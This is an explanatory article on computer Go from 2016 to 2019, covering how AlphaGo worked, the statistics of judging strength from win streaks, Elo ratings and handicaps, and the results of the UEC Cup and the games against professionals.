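# Computer Go tournaments from 2016 to 2019 as evidence of how fast superhuman play spread

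## Go, the programs and the contests

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that play the board game Go. For decades it trailed far behind computer chess. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but a year later very strong Go players could still give programs a head start of 25 to 30 stones and win, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world. No other program could have beaten him then, but several could within about two years. The tournaments, exhibition matches and online games of 2016 to 2019 provide much of the evidence for which programs caught up and when.

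### The game, handicaps and ranks

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Black moves first. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture and remove an opponent's stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who holds more of the board at the end wins. Chinese rules count the points a player's stones occupy and the empty points they surround. Japanese rules count surrounded points and captures instead, which almost always produces the same winner. Many games between strong players end before counting because a player who sees no way to win resigns.

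Black moves first, which is worth several points. In an even game, one without handicap stones, White receives points in compensation, called komi, usually 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. The half point prevents ties. When one player is clearly stronger, the other takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board, and White normally receives little or no komi.

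Amateur ranks are based on these handicaps. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and progress to 1 kyu, then 1 dan. Dan grades rise to 6 or 7, or to 9 on some online servers. One grade corresponds to roughly one handicap stone, so a 5 dan who gives a 2 dan three stones should win about half their games. Grades vary somewhat from place to place. The British Go Association considers a grade on KGS, an online server where many programs played, slightly weaker than the same grade in Europe and rather stronger than in Japan.

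Professional Go associations award ranks on a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan (1p to 9p). Adjacent ranks differ by much less than one handicap stone, and professionals keep their rank as they age. A 9p may be the reigning world champion or someone who won titles thirty years ago, so a program's win over a 9p is hard to interpret without knowing which. According to ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol history in the making*, the French program Crazy Stone was competitive against a 65-year-old professional when given a four-stone handicap.

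Handicap is a natural measure of strength because even games reveal little once the gap is large. A player who loses 50 even games out of 50 might be two stones weaker or ten, and the handicap at which each side wins half the games shows the size of the gap. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan based its prizes on handicap in yearly contests that began in 1987. The winning program played trainee professionals and could earn more for winning with fewer stones, up to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (over US$1 million) for winning with none. When the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, no program had won a prize for fewer than 11 stones. Progress then sped up. The French program MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap in 2008, and the Japanese program Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with four stones in 2012.

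The measure can be badly wrong when the human knows the program. computer-go.info, a website that lists matches between people and programs, gives an example. In 1995 the program HandTalk received a 13-stone handicap against three trainee professionals and beat two of them. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave it 20 stones and won, after playing it many times to find its weaknesses. Later programs played with some randomness, which made such preparation harder but not impossible.

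### How the leading programs worked

The methods that worked for chess did not work as well for Go because Go has far more possible continuations. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that a Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. No computer can search all the continuations, so a program needs a way to ignore most moves and a way to judge a position without playing every line to the end.

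From 2006 the best programs chose moves with Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays the game to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, uses the share of wins to estimate how good a position is, and tries the moves that have done well so far more often. This method brought programs to strong amateur level. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two deep neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that training adjusts to fit examples.

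The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games by strong players on KGS, until its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time; the previous best was 44%. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It was trained on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the policy network had played against itself. DeepMind took only one position per game because, when it trained on whole games, in which long runs of nearly identical positions share one result, the network memorised the results and predicted poorly on new positions. Training also rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty. A program trained this way will give up points to make a win safer, so a narrow margin does not show that the game was close.

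The tree search uses both networks. The program runs thousands of simulations from the current position. In each one, it follows moves it has already examined, choosing at every step the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it, so the search also explores plausible moves it has rarely tried. When the program reaches a new position, it evaluates the position and includes the result in the average for every move that led there. The first AlphaGo evaluated positions by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one quick playout. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

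Every part of AlphaGo contributed to its strength. Silver and colleagues rated the full single-machine version at 2,890 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of games. Without the value network, the rating fell to 2,416, and the policy network alone, with no search, had a rating of 1,517.

More processors make a program stronger because they let it run more simulations in the same time, which gives a larger tree and more reliable averages. According to the British Go Association, Go programs gained little from faster processors before 2006. Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero, likewise writes in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that tree search made strength scale with hardware for the first time. The gains shrink as processors are added. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo rated 2,181 with one graphics processor (GPU), 2,738 with two and 2,890 with eight. A version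 running on many machines reached 3,140 with 176 GPUs, and 104 more GPUs added only 28 points. A tournament result therefore applies to a program on particular hardware, and a program with the same name may play at a different strength a year later or on a borrowed cluster.

### AlphaGo as the yardstick

The dates of AlphaGo's public results serve as reference points for other programs' results. The ratings below are DeepMind's own, from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. They come from an internal tournament among programs, so they are better for comparing versions of AlphaGo than for comparing AlphaGo with people. TPUs are Tensor Processing Units, chips Google designed for neural networks.

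| Date | Opponent | Result | Version and hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | Fan Hui 2p, European champion | 5–0 | AlphaGo Fan, 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | Lee Sedol 9p | 4–1 | AlphaGo Lee, 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017 | Top professionals, online | 60–0 | AlphaGo Master, 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | Ke Jie 9p, world number one | 3–0 | AlphaGo Master, 4 TPUs | 4,858 |

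AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in a match played behind closed doors in London. The two also played five informal games at 30 seconds a move, of which Fan Hui won two. AlphaGo's combined score of 8–2 is less decisive, but it is still good evidence of professional level. Lee Sedol won only the fourth game against AlphaGo, on 13 March, when he had already lost the match. A 4–1 score is consistent with a fairly wide range of strengths, but it does put AlphaGo at top-professional level by that date.

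The 60 online games removed most of the remaining doubt. AlphaGo played them on the Tygem and Fox servers under the names Magister and Master, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, did not reveal this until 4 January. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) names Park Jungwhan, then Korea's top player, among the losers, and *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs* (Morris, 2017) adds Ke Jie. The time limits were short, which favours a program. The game records at CWI, a Dutch research institute, give every opponent's account name, but it is not always certain who was using the account. Scientific American also mentioned reports of one game that AlphaGo perhaps did not win. Still, AlphaGo won about 60 games against strong players, and Ke Jie then lost three games to it at three hours a side, so January 2017 is a fair date for the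 arrival of superhuman play.

On 27 May 2017, the day of AlphaGo's last game against Ke Jie, Hassabis and Silver announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that AlphaGo would play no more matches. It had never entered a tournament against other programs. It can therefore be compared with later rivals only indirectly, through human opponents or DeepMind's own tests.

DeepMind published its methods in two papers in *Nature*. The first, in January 2016, described the design of the policy and value networks, how to train them, and the search that combined them, including the parameter settings for the Fan Hui match. Aja Huang, one of its lead authors, announced it to fellow Go programmers the day it was released, and Persson (2016) quoted his message in a reply calling the work inspiring. The second, in October 2017, explained how to build AlphaGo Zero, a stronger program that used one network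 instead of two, no playouts, and no human games in its training.

After three days of learning from games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. But anyone copying the method had to repeat the training, which took 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, one machine playing at that pace would have needed about twelve years. DeepMind released neither its code nor its trained networks, so Pascutto built Leela Zero, with software and networks that anyone could download.

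### Where the other programs stood in early 2016

Before the first paper came out, DeepMind tested AlphaGo on a single machine against five other Go programs, and it won 494 of 495 games. Silver and Hassabis (2016) rounded this to all but one of 500 in *AlphaGo*, their blog post on the paper, which is the source of the familiar figure of 499 wins in 500.

The near-perfect score is a poor measure of AlphaGo's lead, because it would be much the same for a gap of five stones or fifteen. It also includes games against weak opposition, since one of the five programs, GnuGo, ranked 5 kyu on KGS. The strongest were Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, and Zen, rated 1,888, both 6 dan on KGS. AlphaGo's lead of about 960 points over Crazy Stone is roughly four amateur grades, at the 230 points per grade that Silver and colleagues used in the 2016 paper.

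The handicap games measure the gap better. With four stones, Crazy Stone still lost 77% of its games to AlphaGo (95% confidence interval 69% to 84%) and Zen lost 86%, so a balanced game would have needed more than four. These handicaps were slightly smaller than usual. The value network was trained only on positions with a komi of 7.5, so DeepMind let White keep the komi, which made four stones worth three free moves instead of three and a half.

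The test may have overstated AlphaGo's lead slightly. Zen 5 ran on eight CPUs, while AlphaGo had 48 CPUs and eight GPUs. The versions of the programs that DeepMind obtained may also have differed from those their makers ran on KGS, and every game allowed at most five seconds a move. Still, the result fits the three- and four-stone handicaps that professionals gave Zen in exhibition games in February and March 2016. The best of the other programs played at a strong amateur level, several stones weaker than AlphaGo.

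### The records and the programs

Evidence of how Go programs improved comes from tournaments between programs, games against professionals, and online play. Tournaments such as the UEC Cup, which had run at a university in Tokyo since the 2000s, can rank a dozen programs in a weekend but don't show whether the best of them would beat a professional. Games against professionals, mostly in exhibition matches and occasionally in human tournaments, test this directly, but a match often has only one to three games. Programs also played online, sometimes under accounts whose owners stayed anonymous for a while. Online play provides far more games, but at fast time limits and against opponents whose effort is hard to judge.

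All three are weakest on hardware. Even for the Fan Hui match, computer-go.info lists 48 GPUs for AlphaGo, while AlphaGo's developers report 176, and for many later contests nobody published a figure.

| Program | Maker | Country | First public appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Rémi Coulom | France | 2006, computer tournament |
| Zen (DeepZenGo from 2016) | Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato | Japan | 2009 |
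| CGI | National Chiao Tung University | Taiwan | By 2015, games against professionals at conferences |
| DarkForest | Facebook | United States | By January 2016 |
| AlphaGo | Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | January 2016, announcement of the Fan Hui match |
| Fine Art (Jueyi) | Tencent | China | 2016, online |
| Leela Zero | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | Belgium | Late 2017 |

Four more programs joined them from the end of 2017 on: PhoenixGo, from Tencent's WeChat team; Golaxy, also Chinese; ELF OpenGo, from Facebook; and HanDol, from the South Korean company NHN.

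## How many games it takes to show a level of strength

Beating a professional once, breaking even with professionals and beating them almost every time are different achievements. A program that wins only 20% of its games against professionals has a 67% chance of winning at least one game in five, so a single win is weak evidence even of professional strength. How much a longer record proves depends mainly on the number of games and who the opponents were.

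### The three tests

Each level of strength becomes a test once it has a type of opponent and a chance of winning an even game.

| Level | Opponents | Chance of winning an even game | Fewest straight wins that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Ranked professionals | About 50% | 5 |
| Top-professional | Roughly the world's top ten | About 50% | 5 |
| Superhuman | The best human players | At least 90% | 29 |

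A program is superhuman if it wins "nearly all" even games against the best players, but "nearly all" needs a number. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) calls a program strongly superhuman if it beats the strongest current player at least 90% of the time, and the table uses that threshold. A program also qualifies if it wins most of its games while giving the best players a handicap.

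Results pass a test if a program below the test's level would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so well. They fail it if a program at that level would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so badly, as with five straight losses to professionals. A match of one to three games is too short to pass any of the tests or to fail the first two. A program can fail the superhuman test in two or three games, because one that wins 90% of its games would lose two in a row, or two out of three, less than 3% of the time.

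A program exactly at professional level will win about half its games against professionals. An even score can't prove that its chance of winning a game is at least 50%, but more games bring the provable minimum closer to 50%. By the same 5% standard, five wins in ten games put the chance above only 22%, while 50 wins in 100 put it above 41%.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system expresses chances of winning as distances on a scale. If one player's rating is D points above another's, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

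expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Solved for the rating gap, the formula gives D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. A 55% chance corresponds to a gap of 35 points, 76% to 200 points and 95% to 512. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a 99% chance needs a gap of about 800, as HermanHiddema and Uberdude (2017) worked out in *How strong is Alphago (blitz mode) ?*, a forum thread about AlphaGo's online games.

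Games without a handicap are a poor way to measure very small or very large gaps in strength. A program that wins 55% of its games must keep that up for about 270 games before equal strength can be ruled out. Raising the win rate from 95% to 99% adds nearly 300 Elo points but only four more wins per hundred games.

### What a run of wins shows

Suppose a program has the same chance p of winning each game, and no game affects another. Its chance of winning n games in a row is then pⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p = 0.05^(1/n). If p were lower than this, the program would have had less than a one in twenty chance of winning all n games, so this value is the 95% lower confidence bound on p.

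| Score | Lower bound on winning chance | Elo difference at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 5% | −512 |
| 3–0 | 37% | −94 |
| 5–0 | 55% | +34 |
| 7–0 | 65% | +109 |
| 14–0 | 81% | +249 |
| 20–0 | 86% | +317 |
| 60–0 | 95% | +516 |

A 3–0 score does not show who is stronger, because two equal players will produce one, for one side or the other, a quarter of the time. With a 4–0 score, the 95% lower bound on the winner's chance of winning a game is 47%, so five straight wins is the shortest run that rules out an even match at that confidence level. These figures are lower bounds, not estimates, and a perfect record sets no upper limit on the gap in strength. AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie would have been weak evidence without the 60 online games before it.

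A single loss greatly reduces the lower bound on the chance of winning. A 4–1 score suggests an 80% chance, or a lead of about 240 points, which is the lead Wang and colleagues give AlphaGo over Lee Sedol. But the lower bound for 4–1 is only 34%, slightly lower than for 3–0.

Published bounds can differ from those in the table because some use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals, and Wang and colleagues calculated a lower bound of 0.025^(1/20), or 83%, where the table's method gives 86%. Both figures are below 90%, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics do not fully justify treating the program as strongly superhuman.

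The assumption of independent games at constant strength is never quite true. People learn from earlier games, and programmers may change the program between rounds. If a program plays predictably, someone can beat it ten times in the same way, and those ten losses reveal only one weakness. The bound also applies only to the mix of opponents the program faced, under the time limits of those games. It is invalid for a streak picked from a longer record because it looked impressive.

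Online games can also misstate a program's strength. Wang and colleagues note that people on KGS concentrate less than in a tournament, which makes programs look stronger than they are. Some players may secretly use a program themselves, and anyone can play the same program repeatedly and adapt to it. Both make the program look weaker than it is. These errors may not cancel out, and playing more games does not remove them.

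### How often the best program wins a knockout

In a hypothetical knockout tournament with eight programs, a single game decides each match. One program wins 65% of its games against any of the others, a lead of 108 Elo points, and the other seven are equally strong. The best program must win three games in a row to take the title, and its chance of doing so is 0.65³, or about 27%. Each of the others has about a 10% chance.

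The champion is still the best guess for the strongest program, but that guess will be wrong 73% of the time. If the same program won three such titles in a row, and no program's strength changed in between, the chance that it was the strongest would rise to about 73%.

Longer matches improve the best program's chances only modestly. With best-of-three matches, it wins each round 72% of the time and the title 37% of the time. With best-of-five matches, it wins the title 45% of the time. The gain is limited because, between nearly equal players, a best-of-three match has the same effect as increasing the rating gap by half, and a best-of-five match has the same effect as nearly doubling it (Labelle, 2016, *Elo Win Probability Calculator*). To win half of the single-game knockouts, a program would need a 79% chance in each game, or a rating lead of about 234 points. These figures assume that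 every strong program entered and that hardware made no difference.

### From ratings among programs to strength against people

Programs play each other far more often than they play professionals, but those games alone can't show how strong the programs are against people, because Elo ratings are relative. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) describes how adding 1,000 points to every rating in a group changes none of the predicted results. A group of programs can be placed on a human scale only if at least one of them has a record against people, and the choice of that program can greatly affect the others' estimated strength.

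Wang and colleagues tried to rate a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, that had never played a person. They used its results against older programs, and those programs' ranks on the KGS Go server, to place it on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professionals. The estimate was 3,813 when they started from the open-source program Pachi, 3,419 from Pachi with a larger search, and 3,174 from GnuGo. The world's top player was rated 3,845, so the program's chance of beating that player was 45% by the highest estimate and 2% by the lowest.

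Such chains assume that rating gaps add up. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the Elo formula gives A a 94.1% chance against C. Labelle points out that the normal curve, which Arpad Elo apparently preferred, gives 95.4%, but does not know which figure is right. The disagreement grows with every link. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games mostly preserve the order of players but that the gaps do not add up. If so, a chain of results is better evidence of which program is stronger than of how much stronger it is.

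Sometimes match results don't even put programs in a consistent order of strength. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined DeepMind's results for Zen and seven variants of AlphaGo. A variant with the value network won 70% of its games against one with the policy network, which won all of its games against Zen. Yet Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network variant. In two of these three pairings, Elo ratings calculated from the full set of results favoured the program that lost more games.

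In a more extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, an open-source program from 2019. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs. Its results against KataGo would have overstated its strength against people by dozens of grades. Ordinary tournament entrants were not trained solely to exploit one opponent, so errors that large are unlikely among them, but smaller ones are plausible.

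A program's rating also depends on the pool of opponents it plays. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding many copies of an opponent the program beats can inflate that rating. The Leela Zero project rated each new network by matches against its predecessor. *SAI* (2019), a paper on another Go program, links this practice to inflated ratings.

Home tests had a similar problem. In *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines*, the forum user xela (2018) set GnuGo's rating at 1,500 and rated dozens of programs relative to it. Leela Zero with Facebook's ELF network was rated 3,574 with one minute per game and 4,561 with five minutes. Part of that rise may be real, since more time allows more search, but the only link to human strength was GnuGo, some two or three thousand points below. The one-minute rating was also uncertain by about 175 points either way.

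Games against people are the obvious remedy, though a few may not be enough. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) estimated that its program was about as strong as a top professional. The program did well on KGS, but strong professionals rarely play there, so it also played three commissioned games against two professionals and won two. By the calculation used above, its chance of winning a game against those opponents is above 14%, which is consistent with the estimate but is weak evidence for it.

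### Handicap games after the even games are all won

It takes 59 straight wins in even games to show a 95% chance of winning and 299 to show 99%. Handicap games can measure a large gap in strength with far fewer games. For example, AlphaGo's four-stone handicap games showed that Pachi was weaker than Crazy Stone and Zen. Pachi lost 99% of its games, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's work.

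No single rate converts stones into Elo points, because a one-stone difference decides more games between strong players than between weak ones. In the forum thread *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero* (by Vargo, gennan and And), gennan found from European results that one grade is worth about 50 points at 15 kyu, 100 at 1 dan and 200 at 6 dan. Labelle estimates about 300 for professionals, using statistics on how komi affects their results, but calls the estimate a bold extrapolation.

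The number of stones also slightly overstates the advantage. Black already moves first, so a "one-stone" handicap traditionally only removes komi, according to Nordic Go Dojo's *Table* of handicap values. Removing komi is worth about half a stone, so a two-stone handicap is worth about one and a half stones, or 450 points at Labelle's rate for professionals. A program that wins half its games against a top professional while giving two stones should win about 93% of its games against the same player without a handicap. If a stone is worth only 200 points, the figure is 85%.

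Handicap games can therefore show superhuman strength in fewer games. Five straight wins while giving top professionals two stones would support about the same claim as 29 straight wins in even games, though this requires an extra assumption about how big an advantage two stones give.

A match in July 2026 shows how rough such a measurement can be. Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won 2–1, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The conditions helped Shin, who had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Two wins in three games are consistent with Shin having between a 14% and a 98% chance of winning each game, so the right handicap under those conditions might be one,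 two or three stones.

Handicaps between programs are even harder to interpret. In May 2017, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, told an audience in China that the version that beat Fan Hui could give Zen or Crazy Stone four stones. He said the version that beat Lee Sedol could give the Fan Hui version three stones, and that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than the Lee Sedol version. According to Okun's report of the talk for the American Go Association, Silver also warned that these stones do not necessarily convert to handicaps against people.

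Adding them up gives an impossible result, which is why the warning matters. Ten stones above Zen's 6 dan would put AlphaGo Master at about 16 dan. Labelle places the best professionals near 10 dan and cites a common estimate that perfect play is only three ranks higher. That would put perfect play at about 13 dan, three stones weaker than AlphaGo Master.

Professionals at the event explained that AlphaGo plays safe, slow moves when it is ahead, so a version that receives three stones may let its opponent catch up. A program's training can also distort handicap results. Vargo tested Leela Zero with four stones against KataGo, and Leela Zero won six games out of ten. gennan objected that Leela Zero had trained only with a komi of 7.5 and without handicap games, so the score was not a reliable measure of the gap. People do not have this particular weakness, so stones given to a professional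 are better evidence than stones given to another program.

### Wedd's list and graph

Nick Wedd collected publicised games between people and programs on computer-go.info and plotted those from 1989 to 2017 in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. The graph includes games that a leading program played on a full-size board, if Wedd knew the person's rank and the handicap. It puts the games on one scale by treating an amateur grade as one stone and a professional grade as a third of a stone, so a 1p counts as 6⅓ dan and a 9p as 9 dan.

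When a person loses to a program, Wedd draws a black ribbon over the strengths that the program probably exceeds, running down from one stone below the person's strength, adjusted for the handicap. When the person wins, a white ribbon runs up from one stone above that adjusted strength. In 1997, for example, three trainee professionals, whom Wedd counts as 6 dan, each gave HandTalk 11 stones, which makes their adjusted strength 6 kyu. Two lost and one won, so the graph has two black ribbons from 7 kyu down and one white ribbon from 5 kyu up. This puts HandTalk at around 6 kyu.

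The method controls for handicap, nominal rank and board size, but not for hardware, time limits, a professional's age or practice against the program. Wedd thinks such practice can be worth nine stones or more, and illustrates the differences in hardware by contrasting a 2014 event on two-core laptops with AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Wedd also warns that the ranks come from different national and online systems, and that a "leading" program might be a grade or so weaker than the best of its day.

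How much a single win shows depends on the level of play, because the Elo value of a stone differs between levels. At 50 Elo points per stone, a program one stone weaker than its opponent still wins 43% of the time, so one win is almost no evidence that the winner is stronger. At 300 points per stone, the weaker program wins 15% of the time, which makes one win much better evidence.

The scale ends just where superhuman play begins. A win in an even game against a 9p produces a black ribbon that starts at 8 dan, and sixty such wins produce sixty ribbons in the same place. Only games in which professionals took handicap stones could raise the estimate. The list's last result is from 2 August 2017, so it covers how programs approached professional level much better than it covers later progress.

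## The UEC Cup and the other Japanese tournaments

The 2016 UEC Cup began four days after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol ended, and several of the best programs outside DeepMind took part. Zen reached the final that year and the next. Both editions also led to games against a professional, which provide a way to compare the programs' strength relative to humans in the two years. Japan had three more tournaments by the end of 2019, but the games against professionals stopped in 2017.

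### A Swiss day, a knockout day and a professional

The University of Electro-Communications (UEC), in the Tokyo suburb of Chofu, held the first UEC Cup in December 2007, after an earlier Japanese series, the Gifu Challenge, ended in 2006. The first Cup drew 27 programs. According to the university's plan for the 2015 edition, *「第８回ＵＥＣ杯コンピュータ囲碁大会」企画書* (2014), Monte Carlo methods had just appeared when the Cup was started, and people in the field wanted a tournament in Japan.

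The Cup lasted a weekend. On Saturday all the programs played a Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs programs with similar scores. The top 16 played a knockout on Sunday, with extra games to settle the lower places. The Saturday stage had seven rounds in both 2016 and 2017, so a finalist played 11 games.

A strong program was unlikely to be eliminated on Saturday, since about half the field qualified and a program could lose two or three games and still advance. The title was then decided over four knockout rounds of one game each. Some of the 16 qualifiers were weak, but a close rival could knock out the favourite by winning a single game in the semifinal or final.

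The two finalists then played the same professional on the same day, the runner-up first and the winner second, in the Densei-sen, or "electric sage" match. The event grew out of a 2012 agreement between the university and the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional Go association. Each side had 30 minutes and then 30 seconds a move. For 2016, the University of Electro-Communications' *第4回『電聖戦開催』並びに対戦棋士決定のお知らせ* (2015) listed prizes of 200,000 yen for the first game and 300,000 for the second, and scheduled the choice of handicap for 21 March, the day after the knockout. The handicap was therefore the organisers' estimate of the gap in strength between the programs and the professional, and the two games were a small test of that estimate.

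The results below come from CWI's *Densei matches*.

| Year | Professional | Program | Handicap | Program's result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Ishida Yoshio 9p | Zen | 4 stones | Lost by resignation | 222 |
| 2013 | Ishida Yoshio 9p | Crazy Stone | 4 stones | Won by 2.5 points | 284 |
| 2014 | Yoda Norimoto 9p | Crazy Stone | 4 stones | Won by 2.5 points | 250 |
| 2014 | Yoda Norimoto 9p | Zen | 4 stones | Lost by resignation | 229 |
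| 2015 | Cho Chikun 9p | DolBaram | 4 stones | Won by resignation | 250 |
| 2015 | Cho Chikun 9p | Crazy Stone | 3 stones | Lost by resignation | 185 |
| 2016 | Kobayashi Koichi 9p | DarkForest | 3 stones | Lost by resignation | 231 |
| 2016 | Kobayashi Koichi 9p | Zen | 3 stones | Won by 4.5 points | 263 |
| 2017 | Ichiriki Ryo 7p | Zen | None | Won by resignation | 162 |
| 2017 | Ichiriki Ryo 7p | Fine Art | None | Won by resignation | 157 |

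From 2013 to 2016 the programs won three of five games with four handicap stones and one of three games with three stones. A fair handicap was probably around three or four stones throughout. Eight games are too few to show whether the programs improved by a stone over those three years.

### March 2016: Zen beats DarkForest

The 2016 Cup had 32 participants, including the old program GnuGo as a guest. According to Yamashita's *UEC cup 1st day result* (2016), CGI, from Taiwan, won all seven of its games on the first day. Zen won six and lost to CGI. Crazy Stone also won six, losing to Zen. DarkForest, Facebook's program, lost to both Zen and Crazy Stone and finished eighth with five wins.

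The order changed on the second day. Zen beat DarkForest in the final, Crazy Stone came third, and CGI finished outside the top three, even though it had beaten Zen the day before. Zen and CGI were probably close in strength, and the Cup had too few games to show which was stronger.

The entrants' hardware also differed widely. Crazy Stone ran on 24 processor cores and, like Zen, used a neural network without a GPU. CGI had four GPUs and 40 processor threads. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, rented 16-core machines with four GPUs from Amazon but used only eight of the cores on each. In tests at one second a move, Aya played worse with 16 threads than with eight because the GPUs could not keep up with the extra playouts.

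Three days after the final, DarkForest and Zen each received a three-stone handicap against Kobayashi Koichi. DarkForest lost, while Zen led by about ten points midway through and won by 4.5. In the forum thread *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*, Uberdude (2016) judged that this roughly continued the pace of improvement of earlier years. The top three programs had added neural networks to choose moves, but Uberdude believed none yet had a value network like AlphaGo's.

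### March 2017: Fine Art wins every game

A year later Tencent's Fine Art entered its first tournament outside China. Power (2017), in *The Power Report*, a column in the American Go Association's journal, counts 29 programs from six countries. Yang, in *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go*, counts 30, including Crazy Stone and DarkForest. As always, AlphaGo did not enter. Leela, an earlier program by Pascutto, was also absent.

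Fine Art won all seven games on the first day and all four on the second. Each side had at most about 30 minutes a game. Fine Art beat Crazy Stone in the third round, AQ in the fifth and Zen in the seventh (Uberdude, 2017, *Games from 10th UEC Cup*). It beat Zen again in the final, and Zen lost to no other program.

Fine Art won eleven straight games, which puts its chance of beating that mix of opponents above 76%, by the 95% bound used for other winning runs. But many of those opponents were weak, and in the second round Fine Art captured everything its opponent had on the board. The evidence that Fine Art was stronger than Zen is that it won both games between them, but when two players are equal, one or the other will win both games half the time. Descriptions of the play add some evidence. Hideki Kato, one of Zen's two programmers, wrote that Fine Art had beaten Zen easily, and Power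 called the final convincing.

According to Uberdude in the same forum thread, Kato wrote on a mailing list that Zen was version 14.3, running on a server with two Xeon processors and four Nvidia Titan X graphics cards. Two people in the thread asked what Fine Art ran on, and the only reply was a machine-translated tweet that seemed to say Tencent had invested 10 billion yen. The Cup had once required teams to bring their own computers and limited them to 1,000 watts, but by 2017 they could connect to remote machines. Uberdude did not know whether a power limit still applied. Fine Art may have had much more computing power than Zen, so the two wins are better evidence about the entries as a whole than about the software alone.

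The Densei-sen followed a week later, on 26 March, and was played without a handicap for the first time. Zen played Ichiriki in the morning with the usual 30 minutes and then 30 seconds a move, and won as White in 162 moves. Fine Art played him in the afternoon with an hour and then a minute a move, and won as Black in 157. The extra time matters because Fine Art's earlier games against professionals had been fast online games. This was its first game against a person at a normal speed, according to pookpooi (2017), in *Ichiriki Ryo 7p will play against bots JueYi and DeepZenGo*.

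Neither game seems to have been close. In pookpooi's thread, Uberdude thought that Zen won comfortably, trading territory to simplify the position and avoid the complicated fights at which Ichiriki excels. Near the end of the other game, Fine Art could have won by a large margin by winning a race to capture stones. Power noted that it played a small endgame move instead because that was also enough to win.

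### From three stones to none

A three-stone handicap is worth about two and a half stones in practice. That is 750 Elo points at Labelle's rate of 300 per stone, or 500 at a more cautious rate of 200. A program 500 points below Ichiriki would have beaten him in an even game about 5% of the time, and two such programs would both have won about once in 350 attempts. At 750 points below him, both would have won about once in 5,800 attempts.

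The best programs had therefore improved a great deal in a year, after gaining perhaps one stone in the previous three years. This is likely true even if the right handicap in 2016 was two stones rather than three, which one win and one loss with three stones cannot rule out. If the two programs had still needed two stones against Ichiriki, they would have won both even games only 2% of the time at 200 points per stone, and less often at 300.

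The improvement probably looks smaller than it was because the professional changed from Kobayashi in 2016 to Ichiriki in 2017. Kobayashi was 63 and long past his best years, while Ichiriki was 19 and in form. On the Saturday of the 2017 Cup, Ichiriki beat Kono Rin and Yamashita Keigo to win a tournament for holders of the previous year's Japanese titles. A program that needed three stones against Kobayashi in 2016 might have needed more against Ichiriki.

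Some of the gain came from hardware, since Zen went from running its network without a GPU to running it on four. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo gained about 700 rating points between one GPU and eight, so a large part of Zen's progress could have come from the GPUs. Zen also had a value network by then, and no published test separates its effect from that of the hardware.

The level the programs had reached is much less certain than their improvement. Each beat Ichiriki once, which sets a lower bound of only 5% on its chance of beating him. Treating the two programs as a single player with a 2–0 score raises the lower bound to 22%, or about 216 Elo points (roughly one stone) below Ichiriki. The games set no upper bound on the programs' strength.

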